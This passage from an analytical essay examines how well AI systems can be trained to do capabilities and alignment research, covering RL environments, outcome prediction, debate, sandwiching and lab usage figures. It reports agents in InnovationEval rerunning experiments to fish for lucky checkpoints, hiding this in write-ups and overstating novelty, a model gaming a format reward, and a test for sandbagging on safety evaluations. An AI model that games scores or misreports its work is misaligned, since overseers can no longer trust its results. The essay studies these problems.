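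| Qwen3-8B | Leaderboard pairs | Pairs from Wen, Si and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with reasoning | 25.3 | 20.1 |
| Trained on answers, no reasoning | 77.1 | 63.4 |
| RL only | 72.7 | 65.9 |
| Imitation of reasoning, then RL | 71.4 | 61.8 |
| The same with a different RL rule | 71.4 | 67.5 |

RL did worse than direct training on familiar kinds of pairs, but two of the three RL versions did better on pairs that another team had collected. The changes in the models' reasoning are more worrying. Partway through training, the model trained only with RL stopped reasoning and just gave the answer, but still earned the points for format. When Mule and colleagues penalized short responses, it repeated the same few sentences. The last version in the table, which did best on the other team's pairs, increasingly gave superficial reasons, such as preferring an idea for being more recent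 when the descriptions had no dates. Only the versions trained first by imitation and then with the original RL rule kept giving coherent explanations.

A reward for correct predictions therefore doesn't reliably teach a model to explain them. That may not matter to someone choosing which training recipe to try next, but someone deciding whether to trust a safety argument needs to see the reasons.

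Models can also use past experiments without being trained on them. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 results from nine projects on training or running language models. The experiments had taken 171,862 GPU-hours, or about 65 each. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each new change would help, with or without earlier results in its prompt. Adding results from the same project raised the average correlation between the predicted and true rankings of the changes from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. In a separate test, adding results from other projects raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

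Past results can also mislead. The Nanochat project already used a training method called Muon. Because similar changes had helped elsewhere, a simple statistical predictor predicted that a variant of Muon would help Nanochat too, but it made the model worse. Claude predicted this correctly even without the earlier results. Still, in an automated search limited to 24 experiments, starting with results from other projects made the best improvement 11.6 percent larger.

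Wen, Si and colleagues suggest using a predictor to reward a model that proposes ideas. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas are good and the predictor classifies 77 percent of both good and bad ideas correctly. It would label 77 good ideas and 207 bad ones as good. A developer who used it as a filter could run 284 experiments instead of 1,000 and still find most of the good ideas. The predictor would be much less useful as a reward, because almost three quarters of the rewarded ideas would be bad. The model would also learn to propose whatever the predictor overrates, unless the developer regularly ran some of the experiments and retrained the predictor.

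Outcome prediction can help both capabilities and alignment research, but only with questions that an experiment has answered. All nine of Wang and colleagues' projects were capabilities research, but alignment could provide more of these questions because many of its experiments can be run on an existing model without training a new one.

Transluce, a research group, plans to exploit this in *Foundation Models for Oversight*. It wants AI to write about 100,000 small programs that each run an experiment on a model, and would then run each program on about 10,000 different inputs. That would produce about a billion results, which would be infeasible if each took 65 GPU-hours. One program tests whether a model sandbags (deliberately underperforms) when tasks are labeled as a safety evaluation. It gives the model the same tasks with and without the label, has another model rate the answers,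 and records whether the label lowered the ratings by more than 1.5 points out of 10. An oversight assistant would learn to predict, for example, which kinds of task produce such a drop, and would then practice on harder questions with RL.

Transluce argues that this training data can never be wrong, because it comes from running the code. That is true of what the program returns, but whether the program detects sandbagging depends on how well the second model rates the work and whether the first behaves as it would in a real evaluation. An assistant could become excellent at predicting the program's results without getting better at noticing that the program is a bad test.

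### Training on checkable tasks and relying on generalization

If training on checkable tasks taught models good judgment in general, developers wouldn't need special rewards for research that has no automatic score. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested a simple version of this idea by separately varying the training prompts and the method of scoring answers. The scores came from either a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct, or a reward model, which estimates how good a response is.

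Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. But with a verifier, open-ended answers stopped improving after a while, whichever prompts the model trained on. Further gains required both a reward model and open-ended prompts. This is evidence against relying on checkable tasks alone, but the models were small and wrote single replies without extended reasoning. A large model that spends days on research projects might learn more general skills from checkable tasks.

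Redwood Research's April 2026 post describes much larger models that seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that were very hard to check. Poor results on such tasks may reflect low effort, so they don't show that a skill has failed to transfer.

Bowkis and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Suppose a developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. Nobody can score those designs reliably, so the developer instead trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This teaches it about honesty only to the extent that the tests measure honesty. To check whether the training worked, the developer would still have to judge the new experiments, which the prediction task was supposed to avoid.

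They think researchers could solve this by developing a theory of generalization good enough to predict when a skill will carry over, or by finding better ways to judge the original task. In the meantime, developers could test models on research that people have finished but that the models haven't read about. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes holding out all data from after 2020, then checking whether AI agents make superhuman forecasts and discover key results in major fields.

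Such a test could, for example, check whether a model trained only on text from before 1880 questions the existence of the aether, which most experts of the time assumed. Passing many tests like this would be strong evidence of good judgment. But the tests can only contain mistakes that people have since discovered, and researchers have found few in alignment so far.

In capabilities research, developers eventually find out from the results whether a model has good research taste. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described AI research and development as pretty verifiable and well suited to repeatedly improving on measurable targets.

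As Griffin argues, alignment researchers can't safely wait for such results from a much more capable system. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses handing AI systems nearly all the work of developing their successors. According to the post, these systems would need good judgment even in areas where feedback is poor or absent. Those are also the areas where developers would have the most trouble checking whether training on easier tasks had worked.

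### Dividing a judgment into smaller ones

Scalable oversight is meant to improve the judgment itself. In debate, one of the best-known proposals, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a judge. For example, one model writes a safety argument with 20 steps, a second model attacks the weakest step, and the first model defends it. A person then decides who is right about that step, and the decision becomes the reward.

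This could make expert judgment much cheaper. If an expert paid $1,000 a day needs a full day to review the whole argument but only ten minutes to settle one dispute, the cost per reward falls from $1,000 to about $21. At that rate, 100,000 rewards would cost about $2 million instead of $100 million, and would take about eight years of one person's working time instead of 400. But this only helps if the attacker finds the step that matters and the judge decides it correctly.

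Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods for dividing a research question into smaller ones will work for alignment. These methods depend on one person being able to answer each smaller question clearly and correctly, but some of those questions are still matters of judgment, such as how much an experiment on a model with a planted flaw reveals about whether the next model is scheming. Dividing the work is still worthwhile if the parts are easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment.

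They also object that existing methods don't properly combine uncertain answers. Suppose a safety argument needs ten claims to be true, and the judge correctly gives each a 95 percent chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If they all depend on the same assumption, so that they are either all true or all false, it is 95 percent. If at most one can be false, it is 50 percent. The judge can therefore assess every claim correctly and still not know whether to trust the argument. Debate works best for deductive arguments, where checking the steps settles the conclusion, but safety assessments are rarely deductive.

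RL makes the model more capable, so a reward based on oversight that was reliable at the start of training may become unreliable unless the overseer improves too. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, points out that the tasks people can reliably evaluate don't get harder as AI improves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a model of unequal capability, in which the chance of successful oversight depends on how capable each one is.

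### Hiding the answer from the supervisor

Researchers can test oversight methods on tasks where the experimenters know the truth but the supervisor doesn't. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* uses a setup called sandwiching, in which a weak overseer supervises a model on a task that a stronger overseer can score accurately. The stronger overseer only checks whether the supervision worked. Similarly, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for anyone else. The weak-to-strong experiments used the same approach.

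In a forum discussion, Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the prediction study, argued that RL environments could be built from tasks that are too hard for people but still have an objective answer, such as predicting research results or what someone means but doesn't say. Wen thinks it plausible that training agents on these tasks would directly improve oversight of superhuman systems, or at least generalize to them. One doubt is that once models do better research than people, people can no longer tell whether the work is good or whether a model is doing its best. Wen replied by asking whether methods found on one series of tasks would really fail on others that researchers had held back.

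That is partly an empirical question. A developer could train a model on some subjects with hidden answers, test it on others, and see how quickly its performance drops as the subjects become less similar to those it trained on. This would address Bowkis and colleagues' objection for any task whose answer somebody eventually learns. It wouldn't show that the training works on questions to which no grader has the answer, such as whether the next model is scheming.

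Better oversight would also help with capabilities research, for instance in deciding which of two long-term projects to fund. But capabilities developers can often wait for results instead, so alignment researchers need it more. Alignment researchers may be able to automate some of the work of improving oversight. Carlsmith suggests using AI agents that are good at alignment experiments to test and refine oversight methods. When the experimenters know the right answers, they could score a new method by how much more often non-experts reach the right verdict with it than without it. Agents like those that worked on the ten alignment failures could try to raise that score, but measuring it would require paying human judges or using weaker models in their place each time.

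## What developers train on and which research tasks AI took over first

Experiments can show which research tasks developers could train models on. Evidence about which tasks AI is learning first also comes from what developers pay to train on and what AI now does inside their companies. The companies keep most of this information private, so the public record has large gaps.

### The market for environments

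In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. The suppliers include specialized startups and older data companies, such as Mercor and Surge, that used to sell mostly human-labeled data. Barber and Denain collected these prices in early 2026:

| | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
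| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract between a supplier and a lab | often six or seven figures per quarter |

A lab pays four to five times as much for an exclusive environment as for one the supplier can also sell to others.

Developers trained on mathematics and coding first. By early 2026, demand was growing for environments based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said that labs focus on skills that are both valuable and quantifiable. Labs clearly consider more than ease of grading. They were paying for elaborate copies of office software, while one person in the industry thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking, even though it is as easy to grade as ever.

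Few environments in this market involve AI research. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has offered to pay outside developers to build some based on AI research tasks such as the nanoGPT speedrun. Barber and Denain describe no environments for alignment research.

Labs may have alignment environments that aren't public. They were building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret and partly because they have their own experts in fields like AI research. Both reasons apply to alignment as much as to capabilities. Suppliers often don't know how labs use their products. One founder found it hard to say how much customers used environments for RL rather than for collecting demonstrations. The leading labs don't disclose how much of their RL training consists of AI research tasks, or how they divide those tasks between capabilities and alignment.

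A few alignment examples are public, including OpenAI's red-teaming model and Rosu and Wang's auditor, but nobody outside the companies can tell how typical they are.

Companies also use RL to make models behave well, which is different from training them to do alignment research. Barber and Denain note that two such methods came before the environments for mathematics and coding. In RL from human feedback, people's ratings determine the reward, and in Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles. Leike mentions in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic wrote RL prompts to stop Claude from doing things like blackmailing people. Training on those prompts gives a model no practice in investigating why another model blackmails people.

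The price of environments probably doesn't limit the supply of alignment tasks. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on computing for each task they train on. If an alignment task cost $20,000 to build, like the most complex software tasks, a thousand of them would cost $20 million to build and $2.4 million in computing, together about 2 percent of the budget that Anthropic reportedly discussed. The computing would cost more if each reward required training a model. Even with enough money, somebody would still have to design a thousand alignment tasks with meaningful scores.

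### What AI does in capabilities research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the most detailed public figures on daily use of agents. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, their total running time had been lower than the total time people worked. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny share of their output.

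OpenAI calculated the planning figure by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes, so the figure doesn't show how many of the decisions agents made. If an agent wrote 300 tokens to recommend a new project and 300,000 to program it, planning would make up only about 0.1 percent of its output, even if the agent had made every important decision. Separately, OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

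People also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training).

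METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar unevenness. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

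Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they still struggled with some of them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is a demanding test, since many human researchers might also fail it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

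Choosing experiments seems to be easier for AI than choosing what to study. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and had them decide which experiments to run, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute for its experiments as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score, though the confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times the experts' efficiency). By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores show no such acceleration.

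In TasteVal, somebody else had chosen the problem and the score. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also tested models on research planning, among other tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 percent on average against detailed grading criteria. The average also includes work such as graphic design, so it doesn't show how well the models plan research.

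### Inventing a training method

TasteVal's problems are short compared with a real research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a longer test, InnovationEval, in which an agent has to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The method to match, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), teaches a model to learn from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

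Fable 5 made no improvement. Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains due to luck, Sol's share fell to 15 percent.

Both agents got lucky results by rerunning nearly identical experiments, which gave random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both agents also exaggerated there how new their methods were, so Owen and Bye had to check everything.

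GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably encountered the SDPO paper in training, and Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper in a separate test, but none of the three models matched the paper's score. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. These results concern a single paper, and the companies have since released newer models. Still, they suggest that the agents had trouble carrying out a long project as well as coming up with a good idea.

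The test is a good example of research that people can judge but can't easily train models on. Anyone can compare a new method's score with SDPO's, but each attempt costs $6,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A group of 16 rollouts for one RL update would therefore cost $96,000, and 100,000 rollouts would cost $600 million.

### How much faster capabilities research is getting

If AI is taking over capabilities research, models should eventually start improving faster. METR looked for evidence of this at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, discusses the public conclusions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She writes that Anthropic's models improved about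 twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR thinks AI is probably the main reason they are still improving at that rate, but Anthropic redacted the reasons METR gave.

Cotra then estimates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing to train them and because researchers find better methods. If better methods alone are responsible for doubling the overall rate, researchers must be finding them perhaps two to three times as fast.
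2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. Suppose that both matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labor × computing for experiments). To double the rate with the same computing, labor has to quadruple, and to triple the rate, it has to increase ninefold.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to keep growing just to maintain the new rate. Cotra therefore settles on a speedup of about ten.

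Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold. The agreement is not strong confirmation, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and people often misjudge their own productivity.

Google DeepMind gave a quite different account the same month. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal index of model capabilities kept rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organizational investment.

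In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. If further improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be helping a lot in this way without the index rising any faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have had more recent progress in mind. Either way, the October figures show that AI can write most of a company's code without clearly speeding up its research.

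### What AI does in alignment research

Some of the best evidence on alignment comes from Leike's list of work that Anthropic's alignment team handed to Claude during 2025. Claude wrote almost all the research code, ran standard experiments, and audited other models to find and measure misbehavior. It also did most of the transcript reading, which meant going through records of what models had said and done. Starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it passed the team's interview for brainstorming research ideas.

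In an informal poll in late 2025, the team's managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to the number of people, the tools must have made each remaining person at least 11 to 33 percent more productive (1/0.90 ≈ 1.11 and 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). Anthropic's staff reported a much larger, twelvefold speedup in 2026, but the difference doesn't show that alignment work lagged behind, because they were answering a different question almost a year later, with much better models.

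Leike's list also leaves out some important kinds of work. The team made little progress on training models to do hard fuzzy tasks, and Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If that's right, the lack of progress may be due more to the tasks available for training than to fuzzy work in general. Deciding which research is worth doing would probably benefit from reasoning, but the team would need reliable labels to train models to do it.

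Later statements from labs are less specific. OpenAI wants to build an automated researcher for both deep learning and alignment, but its figures on agents' work don't separate the two fields. The company also warns that it can't assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers raised scores on ten known alignment failures in 2026, but that was an experiment and is weak evidence of how much everyday work the company had handed over to AI.

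Alignment research also has no equivalent of the capability indexes that METR and Google used. Anthropic's audit scores measure how well its models behave, but they could improve for years without any progress toward supervising systems that people can't understand. Nobody therefore has a good way to ask whether AI has doubled the pace of alignment progress, as people can for capabilities.

### Does the order match trainability?

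If trainability decides what AI learns first, then in both capabilities and alignment work, AI should learn tasks that are easy to score reliably before tasks that are hard to score. Among tasks that are equally easy to score, it should do better in the field for which developers have built more environments. The table orders the observations by how easily a program could score the task reliably. These ratings are approximate, and any task can have easier and harder versions.

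| Task | Field | Ease of scoring | How AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research code | Both | Easy | Writes most of it at several labs |
| Raising a fixed score on a small model | Both | Easy | Beats some human results, but not others |
| Complex code for running models | Capabilities | Fairly easy | Fails 75% of OpenAI's tasks |
| Monitoring training runs | Capabilities | Moderate | Succeeds at 79% of OpenAI's checks |
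| Inventing a new training method | Capabilities | Clear but expensive | 15% of the human gain at best, without having seen the paper |
| Reading transcripts for misbehavior | Alignment | Hard to score what it missed | Did most of this work at Anthropic in 2025 |
| Designing new evaluations | Both | Hard | METR found none useful |
| Setting research priorities | Both | Very hard | People still decide at OpenAI |

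The top and bottom of the table fit the prediction. In both fields, AI took over writing code and raising scores early, while people still design the most important measurements and choose research directions. How easily someone can score a task seems to matter more than whether it belongs to capabilities or alignment.

The tasks in the middle fit this pattern less well. Code for running models has a clear test, much like kernels, but OpenAI's agents did far worse on it than on monitoring training runs. The coding tasks may be harder, since a task can be easy to score but still too difficult for a model. Inventing a training method also has a clear score, but each attempt costs $6,000, which makes it a poor training task. For that task, how practical it is to train on predicts failure better than how easy it is to grade.

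Reading transcripts is an exception. The alignment team handed most of this work to Claude in 2025, even though deciding what counts as important takes judgment and nobody knows what the reader missed. Much of the work may have been hard to define precisely but easy to check, like recognizing a bus in a picture. A researcher can look up the passage Claude cites and see whether it supports the claim. Claude may also have missed important things without anyone noticing, so the handover doesn't prove that Claude does the work well.

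The brainstorming interview doesn't fit the expected order, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could pass this test of research ideas when it came out in February 2025, while people still wrote most of the alignment team's research code. But the interview was designed for people, and a person who suggests good ideas probably has other research skills as well. A language model might suggest plausible ideas without being able to tell which ones are worth a month of work.

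Researchers could easily explain away any exception by changing the task's rating afterward. They could say that a fuzzy task AI does well at was easy to supervise, or that computing the reward for a gradable task it fails at took too many resources. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to rate the tasks before seeing how AI does on them.

### Whether the field with more environments leads

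The prediction about the number of environments is even harder to check, because the labs publish no counts. Comparing skills within capabilities gives some indirect evidence. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in mathematics and programming, which labs had made a priority and which RL can easily reward. It found no similar speedup on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks that models must solve without external tools, a setup on which labs haven't focused their RL training.

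One would expect this if practice matters more than having an automatic score, since WeirdML tasks have automatic scores too. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a speedup.

Comparing the two fields directly is harder because the studies measure agents against different groups of people. In the work on ten alignment failures, agents beat the best human ideas, but those came from individuals who never saw a score. Agents still score well below the developers' own models in PostTrainBench, which compares them with whole teams of professional developers. AI did better against humans in alignment, the field with fewer known environments, but a different human comparison could reverse that result.

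### Four other explanations

The pattern at the top and bottom of the table could also have arisen without any special training on research. General coding skill may transfer to research in both fields. That would explain why Claude took over most of the coding in alignment research without any known set of alignment environments, and why the two fields look so similar at the top of the table. Transfer explains less about kernels, because strong general models were still poor at writing them before several groups trained models specifically for that task.

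Commercial demand is another possible explanation. Companies earn money from coding and office work, so they pay for environments, collect examples and build products around those skills. This would favor capabilities research because faster training and cheaper inference are worth money immediately. Demand probably acts largely by influencing which environments get built, so it partly causes the pattern that trainability predicts. It could also act in other ways, such as by leading engineers to spend more time improving tools for commercially important tasks.

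Differences in the supply of written examples may also matter. The internet contains a great deal of ordinary code but relatively few good alignment experiments, and researchers often don't write down why they chose a research direction. But the supply of examples can't explain everything. Very little public code is in CUDA, yet RL greatly improved models' kernels. In InnovationEval, even models that had the SDPO paper or had probably seen it couldn't reproduce its result. A finished paper also leaves out most of the failed attempts and small decisions from which a model could learn to carry out a project.

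Finally, people may hand over the tasks where AI's work is easiest to check in everyday use. A researcher can run a program in a minute but might need a week to discover that a research plan was bad. Even if a model were equally good at both, the researcher would let it write the program first. This could explain why people at OpenAI still set the priorities, and why they took so many steps to correct agents on longer tasks. Misleading write-ups like those in InnovationEval make delegation less attractive, because someone has to redo the experiments to find out which work is good.

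Current data can't separate these explanations, mostly because tasks with one of the proposed advantages tend to have the others. Ordinary coding has automatic tests, huge numbers of examples, paying customers, and results that people can check quickly. Choosing a research direction may have paying customers, but it has none of the other advantages. If AI is good at coding and bad at choosing research directions, any of the explanations could be right, or several of them together.

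The published figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI's token counts and Leike's list describe the tasks people gave AI, while METR's tests and InnovationEval measure what AI could do. The figures for the two fields also come from different dates, and models improved so much between late 2025 and late 2026 that a few months' progress could be mistaken for a difference between the fields.

### A comparison that could separate them

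An experiment would have to change one of these conditions at a time. A developer could give several copies of one model different extra training with the same amount of computing, then compare them on new problems from both fields, including some with a hidden flaw. These results are invented:

| Extra training | Capabilities problems solved | Alignment problems solved | Hidden flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
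| None | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| RL on unrelated coding | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| RL on capabilities research | 55% | 52% | 12% |
| RL on alignment research | 51% | 56% | 25% |
| Imitating good alignment research | 33% | 36% | 20% |

In this example, ordinary coding practice provides more than half of the improvement on both kinds of problems, and training on one research field helps with the other almost as much as training on that other field directly. A shortage of alignment environments would therefore barely slow down ordinary alignment experiments. But coding and capabilities research hardly help a model find hidden flaws, while practice and good examples in alignment do. If capabilities training had also raised the last column to 25 percent, the lack of alignment environments would matter much less.

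Small differences would take many problems to measure. If results on different problems are independent and each model gets its own set, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 52 and 56 percent requires about 2,400 problems per model. For the difference between 12 and 25 percent, fewer than 150 are enough. The question about hidden flaws is therefore more practical to start with, even though each of those problems would take longer to design.

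This experiment measures ability, so it can't show whether people hold back work because it is hard to check. To test that, a lab could give all its researchers the same model and randomly assign half of them a tool that quickly repeats an agent's experiments and points out unsupported claims. If that half hands over many more tasks than the other half, the difficulty of checking was part of the reason researchers kept those tasks. Someone should also inspect the resulting work, since people would also hand over more tasks if the tool made them trust bad work.

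Commercial demand is harder to change in an experiment, but a developer could give capabilities and alignment environments equal budgets and assign good engineers to both. If alignment training still produced much smaller gains on alignment problems than capabilities training did on capabilities problems, lack of investment would be a less convincing explanation for the gap.

Labs could also use their existing records, without any new training, to list when they added environments for each type of research task, when models first matched their staff in blind tests and when researchers began handing the work over. Suppose models start with a 40 percent success rate on two alignment tasks. After the next round of training, their success rate rises to 75 percent on the task that got new environments and to 60 percent on the other. If the two tasks would otherwise have improved by the same amount,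 the new environments added an estimated 15 percentage points.

Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. A list of dates for alignment tasks would reveal much less of that information than details of how the company trains its models, and it would let outsiders check whether models usually become able to do a task after developers build training environments for it.
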